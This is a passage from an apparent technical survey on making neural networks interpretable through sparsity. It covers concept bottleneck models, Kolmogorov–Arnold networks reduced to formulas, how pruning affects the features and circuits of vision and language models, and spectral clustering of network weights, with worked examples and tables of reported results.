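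De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead count how many concepts it takes, on average, to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. This measure allows a class to have many concepts as long as few matter for any one image. Their Mechanistic CBM gets its concepts from the dense network itself, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses the dense network's activations as a list of features, with only a few active at once. GPT-4.1 names each feature from example images and labels up to about 1,000 images for that feature, and a new layer learns to predict those labels.

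| Method | Limit per class | ImageNet accuracy, dense → sparse | Bird accuracy, dense → sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net alone | 5 features | 76.1% → 58.0% | 86.6% → 78.0% |
| QPM | 5 of 50 features | 76.1% → 74.2% | 86.6% → 85.1% |
| CHiQPM | 5 of 50 features | 76.1% → 75.3% | 86.6% → 85.3% |
| DINO-QPM | 5 of 50 features | – | 87.9% → 88.3% |
| Mechanistic CBM | about 5 contributing concepts | 76.2% → 72.2% | 76.7% → 73.7% |

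The rows use different networks, so only the drop within each row is informative. On ImageNet, named concepts lower accuracy by about four points, while unnamed features now lower it by less than one. A four-point drop is small for a concept bottleneck. An older method fell to 62.2% under the same cap, and *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 34.6% with a strict limit of 10 active concepts, still more than double its baseline.

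The cap can also apply to the whole task. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreement with a dense "teacher" model. In sorting news stories by topic, it reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts, within 0.2 points of the teacher. A linear model using more than 31,000 features did no better. The image tasks have at most 102 classes, so it is unclear how few concepts would be enough for all of ImageNet. Because the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, it can also reproduce any shortcut the teacher uses.

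### When the labels are wrong

All of this depends on knowing what the features mean, and the labels are less reliable than the weights. People usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which can miss other things it responds to. In QPM, the Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird share four features, and the fifth appears to detect the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. That label is accurate between these two species, where the feature's value rises by almost four times its average when the eye is red. Across all 200 species, the feature is much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responds to other things. Norrenbrock and colleagues suspect that their features often have one meaning among similar classes and several overall, though this one feature is their only evidence.

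Automatic naming also introduces errors. De Santis and colleagues found puzzling skin-tone concepts in their model of skin lesions, probably because the highlighting they used to mark the relevant part of each image distorted the names GPT-4.1 produced. They treat a concept's name as only a hypothesis about the feature, so they train a new layer on the labels instead of using the feature directly.

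Even that doesn't ensure that the concept names contribute to accuracy. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in VLG-CBM with random words, and on bird species the model still nearly matched the dense model with about 1.5 contributing concepts. VLG-CBM marks a concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the class, a problem called leakage. Their own model did better with real concepts than with random words at three to five contributing concepts, but the advantage mostly disappeared at ten or more. A tight cap on contributing concepts therefore does more than shorten the explanation, because the names may have little to do with the accuracy when the cap is loose.

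However sparse the decision layer is, the rest of the network is no easier to interpret. A sparse decision layer can show that a network uses water to identify snorkels, but not how it recognizes water. The decision layer has about 2 million of ResNet-50's roughly 25 million weights, and the others stay dense. De Santis and colleagues concede that in their model, too, "the concept prediction remains a black-box".

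## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks pruned to a formula

A formula expresses every intermediate quantity in terms of the inputs, so it has no opaque layers or unnamed features. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a kind of network that a user can sometimes prune down to a formula.

### Curves in place of weights

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, a function of one variable, instead of multiplying by a weight. The nodes only add, with no fixed function such as ReLU. If φⱼᵢ is the curve on the connection from node *i* to node *j*, then node *j* has the value

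Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Each curve is the sum of a spline and a fixed smooth function, which Liu and colleagues add to make training easier. A spline is a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly at fixed grid points. With cubic pieces, a spline on a grid of *G* intervals needs *G* + 3 coefficients. Removing a connection from a KAN means making its curve zero for every input, because the connection has no single weight to set to zero.

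A KAN of shape [2, 5, 1] has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 curves. Anyone can plot and inspect these curves, which is the main reason to expect KANs to be interpretable.

### The theorem and its catch

The design takes its name from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. For any continuous function *f* of *n* variables on a bounded region, there are continuous one-variable functions φ and Φ such that

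f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p) )

where *q* runs from 1 to 2*n* + 1 and *p* from 1 to *n*. The right-hand side is a KAN of shape [*n*, 2*n* + 1, 1]. For two variables, 15 curves are always enough.

But the theorem only guarantees that the curves exist and are continuous. They can be jagged, even fractal, in which case a spline can't fit them and training is unlikely to find them. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Johannes Schmidt-Hieber that the outer curves Φ can be highly irregular even when *f* is smooth. Machine-learning researchers had mostly dismissed the theorem as useless in practice.

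Liu and colleagues responded by allowing any number of layers and nodes. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has a smooth representation with three layers of curves, but may not have one with two. They knew of no version of the theorem for deeper networks, but assumed that functions in science are usually smooth and consist of a few simple steps.

### From a trained network to a formula

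The user starts with a KAN that is larger than necessary and trains it with two penalties. One is an L1 penalty, which adds up the average absolute value of every curve over the training data. Liu and colleagues found that this alone did not make KANs sparse enough, so they added an entropy penalty for each layer:

−Σ *s* ln *s*

where *s* is one curve's share of the layer's total L1. Suppose a layer has two curves. If both have an average size of 0.5, the L1 penalty is 1 and the entropy is 0.69. If one has a size of 1 and the other is zero, the L1 penalty is still 1 but the entropy is 0. The entropy penalty therefore favors concentrating the work in a few curves.

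The next step is pruning, which keeps a node only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have an average size above 0.01. Removing a node removes all its curves. Some later implementations also score and remove individual curves.

The user then looks at each remaining curve and guesses which known function *f* it resembles, or asks the software for suggestions. Since the curve may be a stretched or shifted version, the software fits

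*c* · *f*(*ax* + *b*) + *d*

by trying a grid of values for *a* and *b* and finding the best *c* and *d* for each by linear regression. Finally, the user trains the network again with only these constants free to change.

In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the data come from exp(sin(π*x*) + *y*²). Pruning reduces a [2, 5, 1] network to a single hidden node with three curves, which look like a sine, a square and an exponential. After the last round of training, the network computes 1.0e^(1.0*y*² + 1.0 sin(3.14*x*)). The error drops to machine precision, which is how the user knows the formula is right.

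Programs for symbolic regression, the search for an equation that fits a dataset, could also solve this example. Liu and colleagues argue that those programs either succeed or fail, with no useful intermediate results, whereas a user can inspect and correct a KAN's curves along the way. A curve that matches no known function can stay a spline.

### Multiplying two numbers

KAN nodes can't multiply, so even *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* takes some ingenuity. One solution uses the identity

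((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) / 4 = *xy*

The first hidden node computes *u* = *x* + *y* and the second computes *v* = *x* − *y*, so the four curves leading into them are straight lines. The two output curves are *u*²/4 and −*v*²/4. For *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.4, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.2, and the output is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24.

In *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Kucherenko and Shah (2026) ran the whole procedure on this function with 1,000 training points. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error on new points.

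| Stage | Curves | Parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, [2, 5, 1] | 15 | 255 | 0.0072 |
| Pruned and retrained, [2, 2, 1] | 6 | 102 | 0.0005 |
| Known functions in place of splines | 6 | 9 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Pruning made the network more than ten times as accurate, and the final model matches the product to within machine precision. Kucherenko and Shah point out that the identity requires two hidden nodes.

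However, the product also equals ½(*x* + *y*)² − ½(*x*² + *y*²), which needs two hidden nodes as well, *x* + *y* and *x*² + *y*². Both versions simplify to *xy*, so either one gives the law behind the data. But explaining how a particular network computes its answer requires knowing which version it uses, and the network's shape and final error aren't enough to determine that.

Such workarounds also make formulas longer. *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that KANs express some elementary operations awkwardly because everything has to be a sum. *KAN 2.0* (2024) introduced nodes that multiply to address this.

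### When the curves are matched one at a time

The matching step is fragile. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), Sovrano and colleagues attribute this to matching each curve separately. The best values of *a* and *b* that the search finds depend on where it starts, and training the network from a different random start changes the curves themselves.

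Several functions may also fit equally well. For example, sin *x* and *x* − *x*³/6 differ by at most 0.0003 between −0.5 and 0.5. A tiny change in the spline can determine which one is chosen, much as small changes in the data can determine which of two correlated inputs a lasso keeps.

Errors then compound, because a slightly wrong function in an early layer changes the inputs to every later curve it feeds. On one equation from a standard set of physics problems, matching each curve separately gave an average squared error of about 1,300 over three random starts, with a standard deviation of about 2,200.

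To address this, Sovrano and colleagues test each candidate function inside the whole network. They start with the most important curve and temporarily replace it with one of 25 known functions. They train the entire network for 100 steps, record the error, restore the network and try the next function. They keep the function with the lowest error and move on to the next curve. This takes 2,500 training steps per curve, so they also tested a version that needs less compute because it learns a shortlist of functions during training, but it failed to produce a usable model on some problems.

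The remedy reduced the average error on the equation above to 0.74. The researchers then varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds on ten equations. In the best case, the median squared error fell from 9.49 to 0.021. A version of the in-context method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, the best method still matched curves separately but used a different kind of curve instead of splines.

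These numbers measure prediction. Sovrano and colleagues inspected the recovered formulas but did not score how often they were correct, partly because the same function can be written in many ways. *KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) recovered true equations from a related physics collection, using a search for symmetries and separable parts to break each problem into smaller ones.

### Known functions from the start

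Another remedy is to make known functions available during training, so that the network is less likely to learn unrecognizable curves. Bagrow and Bongard (2026) report in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that an ordinary KAN with a multiplication node learned sin(*x*)/*x* accurately, but none of its curves resembled a simple function. Their method, S2KAN, found the sine and the 1/*x*.

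In S2KAN, each curve is a sum of candidate terms, such as *x*, sin *x* and log *x*, plus a spline as a fallback. Every term has a gate that training gradually opens or closes, using a smooth stand-in for an L0 penalty. The method minimizes

½ ln(mean squared error) + β *k* ln(*n*) / 2*n*

where *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the expected number of parameters behind open gates. With β = 1 and *n* = 800, a simple term has to reduce the squared error by roughly 0.8% to be worth keeping. A spline with 15 parameters has to reduce it by about 12%.

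Bagrow and Bongard tested S2KAN on four sets of real measurements. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. The last column gives the share of active curves that match a single known function, stretched and shifted, with an R² of at least 0.99. Each arrow goes from the ordinary KAN's value to S2KAN's.

| Prediction task | Active curves | R² on new data | Curves matching one known function |
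|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an airfoil | 30 → 26 | 0.911 → 0.912 | 14% → 33% |
| Strength of concrete | 448 → 61 | 0.915 → 0.894 | 26% → 82% |
| Output of a power plant | 25 → 16 | 0.932 → 0.937 | 13% → 50% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 30 → 16 | 0.696 → 0.682 | 3% → 25% |

The results for ordinary KANs count against the original procedure, because on real measurements about three quarters or more of their curves matched no single function on the list. S2KAN did much better with little or no loss of accuracy, although the comparison favors it somewhat because the functions used for scoring overlap with those it trains on.

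S2KAN did less well on ten artificial formulas, each tried with three network shapes. Ordinary KANs reached a strict accuracy threshold in 29 of the 30 cases and S2KAN in 23. On sin(*x*²)cos(*x*) − 1, S2KAN's R² fell to 0.80 with the largest network, while the ordinary KAN's was 1.0000.

### Noise, many inputs and ordinary networks

The successful recoveries above used noiseless data computed from a formula. Sovrano and colleagues say that their results don't cover heavy noise or many inputs. The clearest sign of success is an error at machine precision, which even the correct formula can't reach on noisy data. The four measured datasets are a more realistic test, but they have no known formula to compare with.

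Many inputs are a problem in theory as well as in practice. Ni and colleagues consider all functions of *d* inputs whose values and derivatives up to order *m* never exceed 1 in size. They prove that a KAN made only of splines, if it can approximate every such function to within an error ε, needs at least

*C* (ε₀/ε)^(*d*/4*m*)

coefficients, where *C* and the threshold ε₀ do not depend on *d*. With *m* = 2 and an error of one sixteenth of ε₀, this minimum doubles with every two additional inputs.

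This is a worst case, and functions with a simple structure avoid it. One of Liu and colleagues' examples has 100 inputs but needs only one hidden node, because it applies the same curve to each input, adds the results and takes an exponential. Ni and colleagues point out that ordinary networks can also avoid the worst case when their connections match the structure of the function, so this advantage is not unique to KANs.

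Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that small KANs matched or beat larger ordinary networks at fitting functions. Later comparisons support this mainly for functions that suit KANs. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared the two kinds of network with equal numbers of parameters or equal computation, and ordinary networks did better on every image dataset and both audio datasets. Ni and colleagues found that the best ordinary network with at most 5,000 parameters classified 87.5% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 54.8% for the best KAN. With up to 500,000 parameters, the figures were 98.6% and 97.3%.

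Ni and colleagues also used artificial functions to test when KANs outperform ordinary networks. KANs did much better when each nonlinear part of the function depended on a single input. When a part combined several inputs, their advantage shrank sharply, and ordinary networks usually did better with very few parameters. With the largest parameter budgets, KANs again did better on sums of squares of 16 inputs.

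The smooth curves in a KAN have difficulty fitting sudden jumps. When Kucherenko and Shah added a rectangular step to a smooth function, the standard KAN's test error was 0.277, compared with 0.114 for an ordinary network with about twice as many parameters. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train. But in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), which compared the two on twelve classification datasets, the KANs had roughly 16 times as many parameters and took more than 30 seconds to train, whereas the ordinary networks rarely took more than five.

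### Long formulas and short ranges

Even if every curve matches a known function, the formula for the whole network can be unreadable, because substituting each layer into the next multiplies the number of terms. Bagrow and Bongard say that their measure covers single curves and not their composition. In *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), they found that removing connections was not enough to make enlarged KANs compact and accurate, and that the number of layers had to be learned during training as well. The formula for *xy* meets Lipton's standard of simulatability because a person can work through it by hand, but the concrete model, with 61 active curves, is far too complex to meet it.

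Parts of a long formula can still be useful. In one S2KAN that predicts concrete strength, Bagrow and Bongard traced how the prediction for a fixed recipe depends on age. The four hidden nodes that mattered most all used the logarithm of age rather than the raw age, which fits the usual pattern of fast early hardening and slow later gains. One of them accounted for 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals of predicted gain between day 3 and day 365. S2KAN's predictions were also more realistic than the ordinary KAN's. Concrete generally gets stronger as it cures, but the ordinary KAN typically predicted a noticeable loss of strength with age for 63.5% of 181 recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN.

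But the curve behind those 14.2 megapascals is a straight line plus two periodic terms, and concrete doesn't harden in cycles. The periodic terms bend the line to fit the ages in the data, and nothing in the formula prevents the predicted strength from falling at later ages. Any function chosen because it fits over a limited range can fail outside it. At *x* = 10, sin *x* is −0.5, while *x* − *x*³/6, which was almost indistinguishable from it near zero, is −157. The recovered formula for *xy* holds at any distance from the training data because it is the function that generated them. From the concrete formula, a reader can learn how the model behaves during the first year and check that against what engineers know, but can't learn a law of curing.

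## Image and language models pruned after training

The point of pruning a KAN is to make it readable. Engineers usually prune for another reason, which is to make a trained network cheaper to store and run. Many networks can lose most of their weights with little loss of accuracy, so if pruning also made them easier to understand, the benefit would cost almost nothing. (Researchers also use pruning to isolate the part of a network that does one task, but then the aim is to study the original model rather than replace it.)

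### Counting recognizable units

In 2019, Frankle and Bau studied whether pruning ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet would help interpretability, hurt it, or make no difference until accuracy began to fall.

Their measure was network dissection, which has a lenient 5% threshold for overlap. It treats a unit as highly active wherever its activation is in the top 0.5% of all its values. Suppose those places cover 300 pixels, people have labeled 900 pixels "dog", and 60 pixels are in both groups. The two groups together cover 1,140 pixels, so the overlap is 60/1,140, or 5.3%, just enough for the unit to count as a dog detector.

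After each round of pruning, Frankle and Bau reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. They chose this procedure, known as the lottery ticket method, so that the smaller network could learn new representations.

Pruning made no difference to this measure until accuracy began to fall. Among 2,048 units near the end of the network, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they detected stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy also held until that point, and was about one percentage point lower when 10% of the weights remained. All three networks tested, each trained from a different random start, behaved this way.

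With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those (a little over half of the original group) still detected the same concept. But network dissection measures only what each unit responds to. A unit with a tenth of its former connections might be much easier to trace, and this count would not reflect that.

### A score that ignores accuracy

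In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, another image network, by removing individual weights, whole filters (units that each scan the image for one pattern), or the input channels that filters read from. They compared the pruning rate with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS), which is designed to measure interpretability without human subjects. MIS measures whether other images that strongly activate a unit resemble the images that activate it most more than those that activate it least.

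The correlation between pruning rate and MIS was 0.092, so pruning rate accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the score. Von Rad and Seuffert had not retrained the high-scoring networks mentioned earlier, whose 0.1% accuracy was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

Their high scores are possible because MIS measures whether the images that most activate a unit look alike, not whether the network makes good use of that unit. Von Rad and Seuffert give the example of a network that mostly distinguishes colors. It would classify objects almost at random, but anyone could predict which of its units a red image would activate.

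The scores in the final layer are a more serious problem for MIS. Each unit there stands for one class, so the images that activate it most should mostly show that class and its score should be high, but the scores were consistently low. In three of the pruned networks, von Rad and Seuffert also found no significant correlation between a unit's score and how well the network recognized its class. Since MIS does badly in the one layer where the units' meanings are known, the fact that it didn't change with pruning is only weak evidence that interpretability didn't change.

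### Better maps at some sparsities

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and Swin), retraining them after each round of pruning. They used attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a prediction, and measured how much of the marked area fell within human-drawn outlines of the object. They also tested whether a program could locate objects from the networks' features without any labels.

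| Network | Sparsity at which maps and accuracy both improved | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15% | best at 85% sparsity |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | roughly constant |
| Swin | 50%, but one kind of map got worse | – |
| ViT-B/32 | none | peaks at 40%, 60% and 90%, then a collapse above 95% |

Cassano and colleagues call these points "sweet spots". They occur at different sparsity levels in different networks and tasks, and with so many levels and measures, a few improvements would probably appear by chance. A third test measured whether the networks could recognize objects in distorted images, as people can. Accuracy generally fell with pruning, although ResNet-18 improved at some sparsity levels on silhouettes and images with altered colors.

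In the convolutional networks, the map scores stayed level or rose even as accuracy fell. Higher scores aren't necessarily an improvement. The unpruned ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon, and its map covered the fish's body. With more weights removed, the network classified the fish as a chameleon and then as a Komodo dragon, and the maps increasingly marked the scales and the pattern of a net.

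Another common test of a map is to delete pixels in the order it ranks them and see how quickly the model loses confidence. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that pruned vision transformers lose confidence quickly whichever pixels are deleted, so their maps only appear better by this test. The map's advantage over a random order was 0.18 for the dense model, 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed.

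### Fewer weights, as many nodes

Zhang also examined how pruned vision transformers reach their decisions. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class when every other node is fixed at its average. Zhang compared circuits that matched their own models equally well, because a circuit can always be made smaller by making it less faithful.

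The average circuit contained 15.0% of the dense model's 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, and between 15.6% and 15.9% of the nodes in the pruned models. Circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much after pruning as before. The pruned circuits had far fewer weights, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller than their share before pruning.

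Zhang tested whether such large circuits capture anything real by pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, then restoring only the removed weights inside one class's circuit. For the American alligator, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after the restoration. Over all classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the right answer, while restoring as many weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. So the circuits contain the weights that each class depends on, but pruning didn't make them smaller.

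The same experiments showed why comparing a model before and after pruning requires a control for retraining. Zhang scored how well the units that matter most for a class distinguish it from other classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense model scored 0.853, and a model pruned to 70% sparsity and retrained scored 0.791. A dense model that received the same retraining without any pruning scored 0.773, so the retraining, not the pruning, had caused the drop.

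### What happens to a language model's features

For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether the dense model's features survive pruning. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which also supply the concepts in Mechanistic CBM. They pruned three models with one to two billion parameters, without retraining them, and trained separate autoencoders on the dense and pruned versions. Each autoencoder read the residual stream at a middle layer and had eight times as many features as the stream has channels.

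Every feature has a direction in the stream. Borobia and colleagues counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if it and some feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1, and perpendicular ones 0). They compared magnitude pruning with Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

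The table also gives each model's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model and share of weights removed | Features surviving: magnitude, Wanda | Perplexity: dense → magnitude, Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52%, 67% | 64 → 333, 822 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 21%, 79% | 410 → 2,359, 489 |
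| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51%, 71% | 18 → 2,583, 53 |

A high feature survival rate doesn't mean that a pruned model still works. Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every comparison, but it damaged Gemma 3's predictions more. In Llama, half of the features survived magnitude pruning that left the model nearly useless.

Borobia and colleagues were most struck that rare features survived pruning more often than frequent ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The pattern also appeared where pruning did little harm. Removing 30% of Llama's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity only from 17.7 to 20.9, and 96% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 57% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information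 and share their weights with many other features, so removing almost any weights affects them.

Some rare features may instead match simply because neither copy moved far from where it started. The comparisons between dense and pruned models used a single random seed, so the two autoencoders probably began with identical features, and a feature that is rarely active receives few updates during training. The features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random start. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different starts had fewer than 4% of their features in common.

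*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) suggests that this account is incomplete. Duan used a different design, running the same text through the dense and compressed models and using one fixed autoencoder to correlate each feature's activations in the two. Frequent features were again more vulnerable, but damage also appeared at low sparsity. After magnitude pruning removed only 16% to 17.5% of the weights, 61% of active features in a small Pythia model and 39% in Gemma 2 2B had a correlation above 0.9. Most of the others were degraded rather than lost, since fewer than 1% had a correlation below 0.5.

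Borobia and colleagues tested whether the surviving features matter more to the model's output. They ablated the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time, and the average effects on the predictions differed by at most 1.2%. But their procedure replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which misses more than a third of the variance. The resulting errors could easily hide the effect of removing a single feature, so the test may have had little chance of finding a difference.

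### When an old autoencoder still works

Training autoencoders is expensive, so a company that prunes a model would like to keep using the one it has. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, worked out when this is safe. If pruning changes a layer's weights by Δ*W*, then an input *x* produces an output that is off by Δ*W* *x*. They call the average squared size of this error the perturbation energy:

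ε² = E‖Δ*W* *x*‖²

They prove an upper limit on the extra error in the autoencoder's reconstruction. The limit grows with ε² and depends on how well the autoencoder worked before pruning and how sharply its output changes with its input.

The three pruning methods tested, magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, use progressively more information to estimate how much removing weights changes the output. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input is usually about 4, while another weight is 1 and its input is usually about 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the first, smaller weight, which changes the output by about 2. Wanda removes the second, which changes it by about 0.1. SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and −0.5, their contributions cancel, and removing both weights changes nothing. Wanda would count each removal as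 a change to the output.

Gupte and colleagues then removed half of the weights in Gemma 2 2B and tested existing autoencoders at every layer. Magnitude pruning was clearly the worst, as the theory predicts. The theory is less successful at separating the other two methods, since Wanda did slightly better than SparseGPT on most measures. A layer's own perturbation energy also does not predict where the damage will be greatest. The middle layers had the lowest energy but the most damage, perhaps because errors from earlier layers had accumulated.

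Much of this damage did not show up in overall scores. In the middle layers, magnitude pruning lowered the score for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964. Researchers also often use autoencoders to edit a model, for example by switching off a few features to break a learned association between gender and profession. Magnitude pruning lowered the score for such edits from 0.305 to 0.130, while Wanda lowered it to 0.240.

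Perplexity can be just as misleading about circuits. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed whole neurons or attention heads from GPT-2, a small 2019 model, without retraining it. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 rates "Mary" as a more likely next word than "John", and it gets 94.8% of such sentences right. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons by magnitude reduced this to 17.7%, far below chance, although every attention head in the known circuit was intact. One head that normally copies the right name now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong one. Removing 30% of the heads at random resulted in a much worse perplexity than removing the neurons (140 against 75), but the model still got 36.4% of the sentences right.

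### Why pruning keeps the old organization

All these pruning methods try to remove weights without changing what the network computes. If they succeed, the network keeps whatever organization it had. Take a polysemantic neuron that computes

0.9 × fur + 0.8 × wheels + 0.05 × grass

Pruning removes the grass term, which makes the neuron sparser, but it still responds to both fur and wheels because dropping either would change its output a great deal. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. A plot of the network's hidden activations looked the same before and after pruning 95% of the weights.

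Retraining could in principle change the network's organization, but it starts close to a solution that already works. This seems true even of the lottery ticket method, which Frankle and Bau chose for the freedom it gives retraining. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared this method with ordinary pruning on ResNet-50, with 80% of the weights removed. Networks retrained from early weights ended up about five times closer to the ordinary pruned network than networks with the same connections but a random start. They classified 9% of images differently from the pruned network, compared with 20% for the random starts. The lottery ticket networks had largely relearned the solution that pruning had found, which may be why so many of Frankle and Bau's units kept their concepts.

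Unlike pruning after training, limiting the number of connections during training constrains the network while it is still learning. A neuron that responds to both fur and wheels then uses connections needed elsewhere, so training may settle on a different arrangement. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in their weight-sparse language models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with comparable loss. Zhang hypothesizes that this difference in timing explains why pruned vision transformers show no such gain.

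The two studies differ in the degree of sparsity, the models and the tasks, as well as in the timing of the sparsity. Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand, while Zhang's keep at least one in ten. Pruning a trained network to one weight in a thousand is hardly practical, since Zhang's vision transformers had already lost about 20 points of accuracy at 90% sparsity. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would show whether timing explains the difference in results.

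## Clusters in the weights of trained networks

Zhang found that pruning doesn't shrink the set of nodes behind each decision. But the remaining connections could still form separate groups, which a person could study one at a time. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such groups using only the weights.

### The normalized cut

Filan and colleagues turn the network into a graph. Each neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a node, and each nonzero weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They leave out the biases. In a convolutional network (CNN), the nodes are filters, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting its two filters. Using absolute values ignores whether a connection excites or inhibits a neuron.

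A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, and a group's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees. For a division of the network into groups X₁, …, X_k, the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

Σᵢ (strength of the edges leaving Xᵢ) / (volume of Xᵢ)

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

| Edge | x₁–h₁ | x₁–h₂ | x₂–h₂ | h₁–y₁ | h₁–y₂ | h₂–y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
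| Weight | 4 | −1 | 4 | −4 | 1 | 4 |

The degrees are 5 for x₁, 4 for x₂, 9 for each hidden neuron, 4 for y₁ and 5 for y₂. Here are three ways to divide the network in two:

| Groups | Strength crossing | Volumes | N-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂} | 2 | 18, 18 | 2/18 + 2/18 = 0.22 |
| {x₁, x₂, h₁} and {h₂, y₁, y₂} | 10 | 18, 18 | 10/18 + 10/18 = 1.11 |
| {y₁} and the rest | 4 | 4, 32 | 4/4 + 4/32 = 1.13 |

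The formula divides by volume so that splitting off stray neurons doesn't give a low n-cut, as the last row shows. All of a lone neuron's connections leave its group, so the group adds 1 to the n-cut.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. This share is 11% for the first division and 56% for the second. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12 groups. With 12 random groups and equally strong connections, about eleven twelfths of each group's connection strength would leave the group, so the n-cut would be about 11.

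### Spectral clustering

A real network can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one.

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix *A* and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, and compute *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*).
2. Find the *k* eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, where *k* is the number of groups. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
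3. Use each neuron's *k* numbers as its coordinates.
4. Group neurons whose coordinates are close together, with a standard method called k-means.

In the six-neuron example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't help divide them. The second eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0.20 and values of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 for x₁, h₁ and y₁, and −1.25, −1 and −0.75 for x₂, h₂ and y₂. K-means can easily use these values to find the best division in the table. The second eigenvalue is also a lower bound on the n-cut of any division into two groups, so a network with a small second eigenvalue may be easy to split.

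### Why shuffled copies are necessary

Filan and colleagues call a network more clusterable in absolute terms if its n-cut is lower. To measure relative clusterability, they compare the network with 50 copies whose weights they randomly shuffle within each layer. Each copy has the same weights in every layer, including the zeros, but they connect different neurons.

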